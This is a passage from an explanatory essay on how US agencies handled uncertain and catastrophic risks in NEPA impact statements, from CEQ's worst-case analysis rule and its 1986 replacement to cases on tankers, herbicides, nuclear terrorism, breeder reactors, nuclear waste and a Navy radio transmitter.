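The Corps should have begun by stating exactly what it did not know. For example, it could have written, "We cannot predict where a supertanker's cargo would be after the first 24 hours." This identifies the missing information and the point where the Corps' model stops. A statement such as "The effects of oil spills are uncertain" is too general to be useful, because it is true of every port.

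The severe event was the loss of a full cargo inside the bay. The largest ship that the new channel could take sets the upper limit on the loss, and it could carry more than six times as much as the average tanker already using the bay. Following Question 20, the Corps would also have described smaller, more likely accidents, such as a leak from a single tank.

The Corps then had to trace a causal chain from the permit to the damage. Deeper channels would let in supertankers and more large coal and grain ships. A coal or grain ship might hit a supertanker and tear open its hull. Over the following days, tides could carry the oil into the shallow water where young fish grow. Each link needed some support, such as collision records for the crash and measurements of water currents for the spread of the oil. If the Corps had no evidence for a link, it would have had good reason to end the chain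 there.

The harm should be measured in units readers can use, such as square miles of marsh, the share of a year's young fish, lost fishing income and years to recovery. The 98 percent figure shows why the damage might spread far beyond Galveston, but it doesn't mean a spill would destroy 98 percent of the catch, because many fish would be elsewhere at the time. A range with stated assumptions would be more honest than a single dramatic total.

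The Corps had worked most on likelihood, though not well enough. It reasoned that larger tankers would make fewer trips, which would lower the risk in some parts of the bay, but that the risk would rise in the channel to Galveston, where no tankers had gone before. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that the Corps had left out the additional coal and grain ships and so had underestimated the risk of a collision, and therefore of a spill.

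The way an agency expresses a small probability also matters. Suppose one supertanker visit in a million ends in a total loss and 200 supertankers arrive each year. The chance of a total loss is one in 5,000 per year, or about 0.6 percent over the port's 30-year working life. These figures all describe the same risk, but an official who reads only "one in a million" will probably worry less than one who reads "0.6 percent over 30 years."

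Finally, Colonel Sigler would have had to use the analysis in his decision. One alternative was an offshore terminal, where the same accident might do much less damage to the nursery grounds. The colonel had favoured Galveston partly because its port could handle dry cargo as well as oil. With the analysis, he could have weighed that convenience against a 0.6 percent chance of wrecking the bay, or considered whether tug escorts would reduce the chance enough. He could also have accepted the risk and approved the port as planned.

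### Herbicides and cancer in Oregon

In the tanker case, everyone agreed that a total cargo loss could be catastrophic. The herbicide case was harder because nobody knew whether the harm existed.

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) sprayed forests near Medford, Oregon, every year to kill plants that competed with commercial timber. Its 1978 EIS covered ten years of spraying with Silvex, 2,4-D and 12 other herbicides, but discussed the effects on human health only for Silvex. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later suspended the use of Silvex. The BLM kept spraying the other herbicides and updated its EIS with a short EA each year.

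A group of people who lived near the forests or used them sued in 1979. One of the BLM's experts, Dr Dost, admitted that scientists were uncertain whether 2,4-D caused cancer. The trial court found that nobody knew whether there was a safe dose, or what it was, and stopped the spraying until the BLM had written a worst-case analysis.

The BLM appealed without disputing those findings, and the Ninth Circuit rejected all three of its arguments in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983). The main one was that the BLM had to analyse only reasonably probable harms. The court replied that CEQ had told agencies to state how probable the worst case was, so an agency could not omit the analysis "only because it believes that the worst case is unlikely". It also held that EPA registration of the herbicides did not excuse the BLM.

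The Bureau of Land Management (BLM)'s remaining argument was that the rule did not apply to environmental assessments (EAs). This had some merit, because the 1978 text refers only to environmental impact statements (EISs). But the BLM was using its EAs to update an EIS that had examined the health effects of only one herbicide, which it no longer sprayed. If the argument had succeeded, the BLM could have finished the ten-year programme without considering whether the other chemicals might cause cancer.

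The judges recognised that the tanker case was different, because the accident there was improbable and its effects were uncertain, while in Oregon the missing fact was "the probability of any adverse effect". They still treated the possibility that no dose was safe as enough to require the analysis.

In a worst-case analysis of a herbicide, an agency would assume that the chemical causes cancer even in small doses, estimate how much of it people would absorb and how many might fall ill, and say how plausible the assumption was. The Los Angeles Times (1989) describes a worst case that the Forest Service studied for its spraying in California, in which a helicopter accidentally sprays someone who then drinks contaminated water, eats contaminated food and walks onto sprayed land. A Forest Service official said that most residents and visitors would receive less than one ten-thousandth of the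 dose that had harmed laboratory animals. That estimate is compatible with the worst case, which describes a very unlucky person.

### How far must the imagination go?

Critics of the rule complained that an agency could always add something worse to its worst case. The Forest Service's hiker might have been a child or already ill, or the helicopter might have been carrying the wrong mixture. McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, asked whether the Corps should analyse two supertankers colliding in a heavy storm while migratory birds were breeding. She also asked whether the worst nuclear meltdown was one at night or one on a summer Saturday with the wind blowing towards a crowded beach. She supported the rule but thought the tanker judgment left these questions open.

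By 1985 CEQ considered the limitless inquiry a central fault of its own rule. It quoted the risk researcher Paul Slovic, who told it that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". It also complained that agencies were spending time and money on analyses that officials did not find useful. For instance, the BLM had to write an analysis assuming that its herbicides caused cancer, which it considered pure guesswork.

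Slovic's remark was too strong, since agencies could evidently write a worst-case analysis that satisfied a judge. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988) reports that a court found the BLM's analysis for a weed-control programme in five north-western states sufficient. The court's approval doesn't show whether the analysis helped the official who had to decide.

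In a footnote to the tanker judgment, the Fifth Circuit limited what the Corps had to analyze. The Corps could ignore scenarios that lacked a firm basis in evidence and in the project's actual circumstances, which the court called "phantasmagoria". It could also ignore disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely. For example, a hurricane that wrecked the refineries already on the coast would not belong in an analysis of the new port unless the port added to the danger. The plaintiffs had passed this test by proving that a major spill was a real possibility and that data existed to estimate its consequences.

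The footnote excludes fantasies, but it doesn't say which realistic details to include. It can help to compare how much less likely each detail makes the event with how much more harmful it makes it. Suppose the breeding season lasts three months, severe storms blow on one day in a hundred, and a second loaded supertanker is close enough to collide one time in fifty. If these were independent, McChesney's full scenario would be 20,000 times less likely than the loss of one tanker at any time of year. Storms cause collisions, so the real difference would be smaller. The breeding season makes the event only four times less likely and might make it far more destructive, so it belongs in the analysis. The second tanker makes it fifty times less likely and at most doubles the oil, so the Corps could reasonably leave it out. No court adopted this test, but the duty to indicate the probability gives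 agencies most of what they need to apply it.

It works less well for the herbicides, because nobody could say how likely they were to cause cancer. The government wanted a minimum probability below which agencies would not have to do the analysis. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to take the Oregon case in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984), arguing that the Ninth Circuit had overlooked the tanker footnote. The Sierra Club had shown that a spill was a real possibility and would probably do serious damage, whereas the Oregon group had shown only that people would be exposed to herbicides, not that exposure would harm them. The department warned that without a threshold, agencies would have to list every effect that nobody had proved impossible.

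Even the Oregon group conceded that NEPA did not require agencies to discuss "remote or frivolous" impacts. It argued that the rule already excluded them, because it applied only when the missing information was relevant and either essential or important.

The department was right that the Ninth Circuit had set no clear lower limit, but the department's own threshold had a more serious defect. Under it, an agency would have owed no analysis until it knew roughly how probable a harm was, and in Oregon nobody knew that probability. The BLM had concluded that no one had demonstrated a sufficient probability of harm, but that did not show the probability was low. The BLM's own expert admitted that scientists were unsure about 2,4-D, so the possibility of cancer could not be dismissed as fantasy.

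CEQ had already proposed a threshold of this kind in August 1983, in guidance that would have applied the rule only above some initial level of probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms, and CEQ withdrew the proposal in 1984. The Supreme Court declined to hear the herbicide case, which left the Ninth Circuit's decision standing, and CEQ began rewriting the rule itself.

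## What replaced the worst-case rule?

On 25 April 1986 CEQ replaced paragraph (b) of its rule on missing information. The new version dropped the requirement to describe the worst case. An agency that could not obtain a fact now had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects using methods that scientists generally accept. The new rule took effect on 27 May 1986. Agencies could apply either version to an EIS already in progress.

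### Why CEQ dropped the worst case

Before replacing the worst-case rule, CEQ published five questions at the end of 1984, including whether the rule made agencies go beyond the rule of reason and whether "worst case" was the right term. It received 161 responses. Most respondents criticised the requirement but accepted that agencies needed some way of dealing with missing facts. CEQ proposed a new text in August 1985 and received 184 comments, including 81 from business and industry, 30 from public interest groups and 15 from federal agencies. A majority favoured an amendment.

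CEQ believed that the Ninth Circuit had stretched the worst-case rule beyond the rule of reason, the courts' principle that a review need not cover remote and highly speculative consequences. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) recounts that the court ordered the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to analyse its herbicides, then in 1984 found the BLM's worst-case analysis inadequate. An agency had to analyse the worst case first, whether or not credible data supported it, and only then discuss how likely it was.

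In the preamble to the final rule, printed in the Federal Register, CEQ said it still agreed with the 1978 version that agencies should disclose what they didn't know, find it out if they reasonably could, and evaluate the foreseeable harm even if they couldn't. But it objected to the 1978 method, which it called "unproductive and ineffective" and liable to "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

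Some commenters suspected that agencies didn't want to admit the harm their favourite projects might do. They asked CEQ to check whether worst-case analysis was impossible before abolishing it. CEQ replied that it had never said the technique was impossible, only that it was flawed, and that the new rule would give reluctant agencies no "escape route". Others warned that environmental protection would suffer. CEQ called this incorrect and said that a "less sensational" approach would lead to better decisions.

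These answers were mostly predictions. Commenters wanted worked examples, which CEQ put off until it could issue new guidance. CEQ also promised to monitor how agencies applied the rule. It had few people for either task, since its support staff had fallen from over seventy in the early 1970s to fewer than ten in 1986 (Fogleman, *Worst Case Analyses*, 1987).

CEQ also stopped requiring agencies to say how likely a severe outcome was, though it encouraged them to include a probability when the data were "relatively reliable". The 1978 rule had not insisted on a number, so it did not force agencies to make one up that could mislead officials. Without any indication of probability, an official reading about a supertanker losing its cargo in Galveston Bay can't tell whether the risk is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

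### The four steps

If the Army Corps of Engineers had reviewed the Galveston port under the 1986 rule, it would first have stated that it could not predict where oil spilled from a supertanker would be after 24 hours.

The agency would then have explained that the days its model left out mattered because they would determine whether a spill fouled one stretch of the channel or ruined a year's catch. An agency could complete the first step just by admitting the gap, but the second requires it to connect the gap to a particular harm.

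The agency next had to summarize the existing credible scientific evidence, such as tidal records, reports on earlier tanker wrecks and tests of how oil affects young fish. CEQ defined "credible" as "capable of being believed", which it took from a dictionary. It used "scientific" to mean that the evidence came from methodical study, so economic or historical research could count. The agency also had to include responsible opposing views that met the same standard. If a serious study had linked the herbicide 2,4-D to cancer, for example, the BLM would have had to report it alongside any studies it found more convincing.

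Finally, the agency had to evaluate the impacts. Under CEQ's 1985 draft, it would have had to evaluate only the evidence. Commenters pointed out that an agency could then review studies without saying what its project might do, so CEQ corrected the wording. Under the corrected wording, the Corps would have had to project the oil's movement beyond the first day, much as the Fifth Circuit had ordered under the old rule.

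CEQ declined to require any particular method. Several commenters wanted formal risk assessment, but CEQ answered that information gaps varied too much for a single method and that any it prescribed might soon be out of date. Its examples of accepted practice were literature searches and peer review. These are undemanding, since a literature search collects existing findings and peer review checks someone's work, but neither predicts how much harm a spill would do.

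CEQ was equally flexible about how many outcomes an agency should describe. One commenter suggested keeping the "spectrum of events" from the 1981 guidance, which CEQ was withdrawing. CEQ replied that the scope should depend on the evidence, so an agency might need to describe a wide range of impacts for one project and only a few for another.

### When an unlikely catastrophe still counts

Agencies could not ignore a disaster just because it was improbable. The last sentence of the new paragraph defined "reasonably foreseeable" impacts to include catastrophic ones "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, did not rest on pure conjecture, and stayed within the rule of reason.

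CEQ had earlier taken a different view. The guidance it proposed in 1983 and later withdrew would not have counted effects with "an extremely low probability of occurrence" as reasonably foreseeable. Masterman, who defended the 1986 repeal, thought the earlier proposal had confused foreseeability with likelihood. A foreseeable event is one that somebody can describe and explain in advance, even if it is very rare.

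The 1986 rule would have covered the loss of a supertanker, even though it might happen only once in a million visits. Engineers know how ships collide and how hulls tear, and the Corps had data on the currents, so it could support each step from the permit to the dead fish with evidence. The rule would not have covered a scenario in which every step was a guess, even if nobody could prove it false.

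### What triggers the duty?

A rule that mentions credible evidence might require an agency to do an analysis only if it first finds credible evidence of harm. Or it might require one as soon as the agency finds that information is missing, and require the agency to base the analysis on credible evidence.

One commenter argued that scientific credibility was a standard for the analysis and not a threshold for starting it, and CEQ replied, "This comment is correct." When another commenter wanted credibility to be the trigger, CEQ answered that the trigger was incomplete or unavailable information. An agency therefore couldn't use a lack of credible evidence of danger as a reason to leave an information gap out of its EIS.

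The text of the rule is less clear than these answers. It applied to missing information about "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, and an unlikely catastrophe counted as reasonably foreseeable only if credible evidence supported the analysis. An agency could reason that a catastrophe without such evidence was not foreseeable, and that it therefore had no duty to discuss the missing information. CEQ's distinction holds up well for ordinary harms, but for unlikely catastrophes the duty itself can depend on whether the evidence standard is met.

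*Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, interprets the amendment in roughly this way. It supports the change and describes the new rule as a "qualitative probability threshold", which limits an EIS to effects that credible evidence has shown to be reasonably foreseeable. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it is hard to reconcile with what CEQ told the commenters.

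### A hazard with no evidence

The difficulty is greatest when a hazard is too new to have been studied. Suppose the company with the engineered microbe applies for its permit, and an ecologist suggests that the microbe might pass its new genes to other soil bacteria. Over several decades, those bacteria might release enough nitrogen to choke nearby streams. Nobody has tested the idea, and no known experiment could settle it.

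Under the 1978 rule, if the possibility was important to the decision, the agency would have had to describe the choked streams and say how plausible it found them. Under the 1986 rule, it would disclose that it didn't know whether this could happen and explain why the question mattered. It might then have nothing to summarise, so the least studied hazards could get the shortest discussion. Fogleman pointed out that an agency that considered none of the evidence credible could comply merely by disclosing the gap and its relevance.

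An agency acting in good faith could do more, because CEQ allowed "theoretical approaches" as well as research methods, so the evidence did not have to be about this microbe. Biologists know that bacteria exchange genes, and ecologists have studied what excess nitrogen does to streams. The agency could use this knowledge to examine each step in the ecologist's story, even though nobody had observed the whole sequence. An appeals court had said in 1973 that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable" but could not avoid a review just because the review involved some forecasting.

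The agency itself first decides whether the evidence is credible, even though it may want to approve the project. An empty summary can mean either that scientists looked hard for the danger and found no sign of it or that they never looked. The duty to obtain information would sometimes have helped, but it also covered only reasonably foreseeable impacts, so an agency that dismissed the hazard as unforeseeable would have avoided that duty as well.

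### How the old rule survived in the Ninth Circuit

For three years the repeal had little effect in the western states. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit ordered worst-case analyses in two cases where an agency had not obtained missing information. One concerned the effect of the Methow Valley ski resort on deer. The other concerned the Elk Creek Dam, which the Corps was planning on a tributary of the Rogue River in Oregon. The plaintiffs feared that the dam would make the Rogue muddier and change its temperature.

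The judges addressed the repeal in footnotes, writing that the 1978 rule had merely codified earlier court decisions about what NEPA required. If so, CEQ could not remove the duty by deleting its own regulation, because the duty came from the statute.

For this argument, the Ninth Circuit relied on its own herbicide decisions, which relied on the Fifth Circuit's judgment in the tanker case. The Fifth Circuit had written that the rule "merely codifies these judicially created principles". But Masterman shows that those principles were more general, above all that agencies must make reasonable forecasts when they lack information. The Fifth Circuit had described the worst-case technique itself as CEQ's innovation.

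Nicholas Yost, who led the drafting of the 1978 regulations as CEQ's general counsel, agreed with the Ninth Circuit. He maintained that the worst-case requirement, "though not the nomenclature", had existed before CEQ wrote it down.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this history in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). In an opinion by Justice Stevens, it held that NEPA itself does not require agencies to address uncertainty with a worst-case analysis. Earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental impacts "even in the face of substantial uncertainty", but not to use this particular method. The worst-case requirement had originated with CEQ, which was therefore free to withdraw it.

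Stevens then concluded that the new rule deserved substantial deference. Courts may defer less to an agency that has contradicted its earlier position, but he thought the heavy criticism of the old rule was a good reason for the change. He also accepted CEQ's account that it had kept the duty to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact" while basing the description on scientific opinion.

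An environmental group argued that the old rule still applied to the ski resort, because the Forest Service had begun its EIS long before May 1986. Stevens answered that agencies could choose to apply the new version to an EIS still in progress.

CEQ removed all its rules in 2025, including the four steps that the Court had upheld, but the decision still stands. The worst-case duty did not come back, because the Court had held that it was never part of NEPA. Agencies still have the general obligation, from the early cases, to describe foreseeable impacts despite uncertainty.

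### Was the repeal a mistake?

Masterman, a former acting deputy general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, published her defence of the repeal before the Supreme Court ruled. She feared agencies would spend their limited money on worst-case analyses that could survive a lawsuit and neglect better techniques such as risk assessment. If the courts found the worst-case duty in NEPA itself, only Congress could replace it when a better method appeared. She also thought officials would reasonably ignore a scenario they knew was guesswork, so environmental concerns might count for less.

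Her point about being stuck with one method is good, but her point about guesswork is weaker. The required indication of probability could help an official decide how much weight to give a scenario, depending on whether it was far-fetched or fairly plausible.

Tutchton (1989), in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, gave a less flattering explanation for the repeal. He argued that the rule fell because it protected the environment too well, by making agencies admit how badly their projects might turn out and by helping opponents win in court. Fogleman's account of the comments fits this to some extent. Business and industry generally supported CEQ, environmental organisations opposed it, and most of the federal agencies that commented wanted a change. But this doesn't establish the agencies' motives. They could have found the analyses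 embarrassing and also sincerely thought them a waste of time.

Tutchton's example was the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that struck a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989, about five weeks before the Supreme Court's decision, and spilled over ten million gallons of crude oil. He was working in Juneau for the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund at the time. According to Exxon, tankers had made nine thousand successful passages through Prince William Sound before the accident.

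Nine thousand safe passages are weaker evidence about rare accidents than one might expect. If the true risk had been one in 5,000 per passage, there would still have been about a 16 percent chance of completing all nine thousand safely. A good record suggests that a disaster is rare, but it does not justify leaving the disaster out of the analysis.

The spill is less useful as an argument against the 1986 rule, because that rule would have covered it. Tankers had run aground before, and scientists knew a good deal about oil and seabirds. The two versions of the rule differ more in cases like the herbicides in Oregon, where the evidence of any danger was in doubt.

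Tutchton believed CEQ had changed little except the name. The new rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, and courts had never let an EIS rest on pure conjecture. He urged judges to interpret the new rule in light of the old worst-case decisions, but conceded that they could also use its new wording to narrow the duty.

He went too far in claiming that both versions applied in exactly the same circumstances. The 1978 rule required a worst-case analysis only if the missing information was "essential" or "important". The 1986 rule dropped both words from paragraph (b), so agencies had to go through the four steps for any relevant information they couldn't obtain. It also limited the duty to reasonably foreseeable impacts. Agencies therefore had to discuss more of the ordinary gaps in their information, but could say less about the least foreseeable dangers.

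Even the Michigan Note concluded that the amendment alone was unlikely to bring about the major changes agencies needed to make in how they prepared EISs.

### Terrorist attacks on nuclear sites

After the attacks of September 2001, courts had to decide whether a nuclear review must cover terrorism. The question is a hard test for the ideas behind the 1986 rule, because nobody can calculate the probability that terrorists will attack a particular building, which makes that probability unavailable in CEQ's sense. The physical consequences are easier to study, since engineers can estimate what an explosion would do to a container of nuclear waste without knowing how likely an attack is.

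The first case was about a new storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and several allies challenged the site's approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants. The NRC had considered an attack so "remote and speculative" that it did not have to examine the consequences, as Judge Thomas explained in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006).

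The Ninth Circuit held that the NRC had violated NEPA by categorically refusing to consider a terrorist attack, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). JURIST's *Appeals court rules nuclear plant expansion must be weighed for terror risk* (2006) reports that the judges saw a contradiction between the NRC's position and its plan for a "top to bottom" security review. The NRC could not easily call an attack too remote for environmental review while treating it as likely enough to justify a security review.

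The plant's owner asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Justice Department's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* lists, as one question, whether the NRC had to consider an attack even if nobody could meaningfully quantify the risk. By the logic of CEQ's 1986 answers, being unable to quantify the risk was a reason to start the analysis. But CEQ's rule formally applied only to an EIS, and the NRC had written an EA. The Supreme Court did not take the case.

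Three years later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result. The NRC was granting the Oyster Creek nuclear plant a twenty-year licence renewal, and New Jersey wanted the EIS to discuss a terrorist attack from the air. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that the court, in *New Jersey v. NRC*, found the effects of an attack too speculative and remote to have been "caused" by the renewal. The post calls this part of the decision troubling and criticizes the judges for not even acknowledging NEPA's purposes.

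CEQ's four steps concerned the impacts of a proposed action. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a harm that the licence does not cause is not an impact of the action, so it doesn't matter how much the agency knows about it.

Terrorists, not the NRC, would be to blame for an attack, but blame is a poor test for a study meant to inform a decision. The Fifth Circuit's test in the tanker case, whether the project would make the disaster significantly more likely, is more useful here. A new store of spent fuel gives attackers a new target, and a licence renewal keeps a reactor running for twenty more years, during which an attack could release radiation from it. Both decisions increase the danger to some degree, so there is a good case for at least discussing it in both reviews.

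The Ninth Circuit's version of the duty was fairly modest. The NRC wrote a supplement to its EA for Diablo Canyon, and the Mothers for Peace sued again, arguing that the supplement was inadequate and that they should see sensitive security information in a closed hearing. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, an opinion by the same judge, Thomas (2011), the court rejected both claims, so the group could not see all the information behind the analysis it had won.

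In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied its 2006 precedent to the redevelopment of a four-block Navy site in downtown San Diego. The court confirmed that the Navy had to address the environmental consequences of a possible terrorist attack. It found that the Navy had considered the relevant factors, and it let the project go ahead with an EA and a finding of no significant impact.

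## How has impact review handled technologies with no track record?

When the Forest Service, the Army Corps and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) wrote their reviews, they could consult the history of earlier ski resorts, tanker wrecks and herbicide spraying. Other agencies have had much less history to consult, because they had to predict the effects of something nobody had yet used at full scale. Courts have heard disputes over such cases involving a new kind of reactor, permanent storage for nuclear waste, a submarine transmitter, engineered bacteria and particle colliders.

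### Breeder reactors and the timing problem

Ordinary nuclear reactors run on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder reactor also turns the far more common uranium-238 into plutonium, another fuel. After about ten years it has made enough to refuel itself and start a second reactor of similar size. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the government's nuclear programme, made a breeder cooled by liquid sodium its main civilian project. President Nixon promised in 1971 to complete a successful demonstration by 1980, and the AEC expected to spend more than $2 billion.

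The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accepted that it owed an environmental impact statement (EIS) for each major test facility and demonstration plant. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information wanted an EIS for the whole programme, covering what would happen if utilities built breeder reactors across the country. The AEC replied that to do that it would have "to look into the crystal ball". The trial judge agreed that no EIS was due until the AEC built a demonstration plant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972). He had told the lawyers in court that nobody needs an EIS when the technology is only E = mc² and that somebody must write one long before there are a thousand breeders, and he had asked them where between those points it becomes necessary.

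In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the trial judge's decision. Judge Skelly Wright explained that an environmental impact statement written early in the research would consist of guesswork. A statement written after the technology had been proven would be accurate but nearly useless, because the government would already have spent the money and neglected the alternatives.

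Late information has less effect because much of the money has already been spent. Suppose a breeder reactor and a rival technology would each cost $2 billion to develop and would be equally useful, but the breeder would do $500 million more environmental damage. At the start, the rival is the better choice. Once the government has spent $1.8 billion on the breeder, finishing it would cost $700 million, including the environmental damage, while switching would cost the full $2 billion. Even an official with no attachment to the breeder would then have good reason to finish it.

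Wright told agencies to weigh four questions:

- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much can the agency already say about its effects, and about the alternatives?
- How far is the spending closing off other options?
- How severe would the effects be if the technology succeeded?

Wright thought all four pointed to an immediate EIS. The AEC had already published a cost-benefit analysis that forecast 49 breeder plants in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the 2000s, but put no figure on the environmental costs. He reasoned that if these forecasts were good enough to persuade Congress to pay, similar forecasts were good enough for an EIS. The AEC also knew roughly how much waste one plant would produce, so it could estimate the total. It expected about 600,000 cubic feet of high-level waste by 2000.

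The AEC could write a fairly general EIS for the programme, amend it as it learned more, and write a more detailed one for each plant later. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) calls this a "tiered" approach. An agency that thought it was too early for an EIS would have to explain why, and Wright suggested that it reconsider regularly, perhaps every year.

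The Institute had not asked the court to halt the programme, so work continued. Environmental Law Reporter (1975) describes growing criticism of the breeder on environmental, safety and economic grounds. In 1983 Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant on the Clinch River in Tennessee, and utilities built none of the 49 plants forecast for that decade. Wright had relied on the AEC's optimism when he called commercial use "far from speculative", and he turned out to be wrong. His answer on closed options has held up better, because the AEC admitted that the programme was slowing work on other new technologies, and that harm did not depend on whether the breeder succeeded.

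The Supreme Court soon cut back this approach. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) it held that judges could not use their own balancing test to demand an EIS before an agency had made a proposal. In 1979 it held that a request to Congress for funding did not count as a proposal, although Wright had treated the annual funding requests for the breeder as one. Agencies therefore became freer to postpone a review while their research spending closed off other options.

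### Nuclear waste that never leaks

Nuclear reactors produce waste that stays dangerous for a very long time. In the 1970s the government planned to seal the waste deep underground, but it had not chosen a site, and nobody had ever run such a repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work, still had to decide whether to license new reactors that would add to the waste.

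The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a single table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, Table S-3, for its licensing boards to use in every reactor case. The boards were to assume that the long-term storage of certain wastes would have no significant environmental impact. Lawyers called this the "zero release" assumption, as the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983) explains. The case brief *Baltimore Gas And Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* reports that the NRC expected a repository in bedded salt to stay intact and judged the evidence that it would find a suitable site to be "tentative but favorable".

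The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the table in court for most of a decade. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit relied on the breeder decision to rule against a licensing board that had refused to evaluate future fuel-reprocessing plants because nobody could yet identify them. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on procedural grounds in 1978. In 1982 the appeals court struck down the table again. By then the NRDC was arguing that the table's numbers did not show how uncertain the zero was or how a leak might affect people's health.

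Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes two very different descriptions of the assumption. In one, it is "a single figure in an entire Table" that the NRC had designed to be cautious. In the other, it must mean no effect on the human race for at least 250,000 years.

Zero is an odd estimate of how much a repository might leak. The amount can't be negative, so the average of all the possibilities is above zero unless a leak is impossible. The NRC could defend the zero only as a rounded figure, and it more or less did so. It argued that the total still overstated the harm because the agency had inflated other figures in the table, for instance by assuming that all the gases in the fuel would escape before workers sealed the repository.

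The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this in June 1983. Justice O'Connor pointed out that the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainties when it made the rule. She added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. This deference is reasonable because judges are badly placed to correct a forecast about salt beds, but it also means that courts check an agency least where its forecasts are most likely to be wrong.

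The NRC's forecast that it would find a site now looks too optimistic. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which is volcanic rock rather than salt, but the project later stalled, and the country still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors. A separate repository in New Mexico stores military waste in bedded salt. In 2014 a drum there burst and released a small amount of radioactivity above ground. That accident doesn't refute the NRC's assumption of zero release, which applied only after a repository was sealed. Nobody has yet sealed a repository of the kind the NRC had in mind and monitored it long enough to test that assumption.

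### A submarine transmitter and a batch of new studies

To receive the Navy's very low frequency radio signals, a submarine must come near the surface or send up a buoyed antenna, and either makes it easier to find. Extremely low frequency (ELF) waves reach 300 to 400 feet below the surface, but transmitting them takes miles of antenna. In 1969 the Navy began running a test transmitter with 28 miles of antenna near Clam Lake, Wisconsin. It later proposed a system with 2,400 miles of buried cable, which President Carter shelved in 1978 because of its cost and public opposition. In October 1981 President Reagan approved a smaller version, with an upgraded transmitter at Clam Lake and 56 miles of antenna in Michigan.

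Nobody knew whether years of exposure to these waves would harm people, animals or plants. The Navy had addressed the question in an EIS in 1972, a supplement in 1975 and another EIS in 1977, and had commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found no convincing evidence of harm apart from electric shocks, but recommended more research on fish, bees, birds and the nervous systems of mammals.

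A committee set up by Wisconsin's governor was less satisfied with the early work. It objected that the Navy had no environmental data from before the Clam Lake transmitter was built, so later surveys had no baseline. The antenna also ran only intermittently during the tests, unlike a working system. Both problems are common with prototypes, but the Navy could have avoided the first cheaply by surveying the site before construction.

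Wisconsin sued in 1983, and a Michigan county joined the case. In *State of Wis. v. Weinberger* (1984), Judge Barbara Crabb of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the Navy had restarted the project in 1981 without reviewing any of the research since 1977. Some experiments suggested that biological effects appeared only in narrow "windows" of frequency or intensity. One window was probably at 75 hertz, within the 72 to 80 hertz range where the Navy's system would operate.

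The windows mattered because the Navy had taken reassurance from decades of experience with 60-hertz power lines. If the windows were real, a safe record at 60 hertz would be little evidence of safety at 75 hertz, and a weak field might have an effect that a stronger one did not. Crabb called the research "equivocal" and did not find that the transmitter was dangerous, but she ordered the Navy to stop construction until it had written a supplemental EIS.

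The Seventh Circuit reversed Crabb's decision that August in *State of Wisconsin v. Weinberger* (1984), holding that an agency must supplement an EIS only if new information gives a "seriously different picture" of the likely harm. The court counted only research available in 1981, which excluded over half of the fourteen items Crabb had relied on, but the judges thought even the later studies fell short. Researchers had found birth defects in miniature pigs, for example, but had used far stronger fields than the Navy would. Nancy Wertheimer, who had studied cancer in people living near high-current power lines, described her own work as "exploratory".

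The Seventh Circuit's test works well when a new study reveals a clear new harm, but less well when research only makes an old reassurance less certain. The conclusion in 1977 was that there was "no substantial evidence" of harm, and a few puzzling results can give a careful official reason to doubt that conclusion without showing harm. The judges also dismissed some studies because of the strength of the fields, even though the windows cast doubt on that kind of reasoning. But they did not want the Navy to start a formal reassessment "every time some bit of new information appeared".

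The panel disagreed about whether the Navy had violated NEPA, but all three judges thought that stopping construction was wrong. The Navy considered the transmitter essential to national defence, and it had promised to monitor the effects and shut the system down if harm appeared. It had already begun the supplemental EIS, which it could not finish before April 1985.

The Navy ran the Wisconsin and Michigan transmitters until 2004. In 2002 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified extremely low frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because of studies of childhood leukaemia in homes with stronger fields. Wertheimer's exploratory study had started that line of research. The classification reflects limited evidence and doesn't show that the Navy's antennas made anyone ill, but it suggests that her study deserved more than a quick dismissal.

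### Engineered bacteria on a potato field

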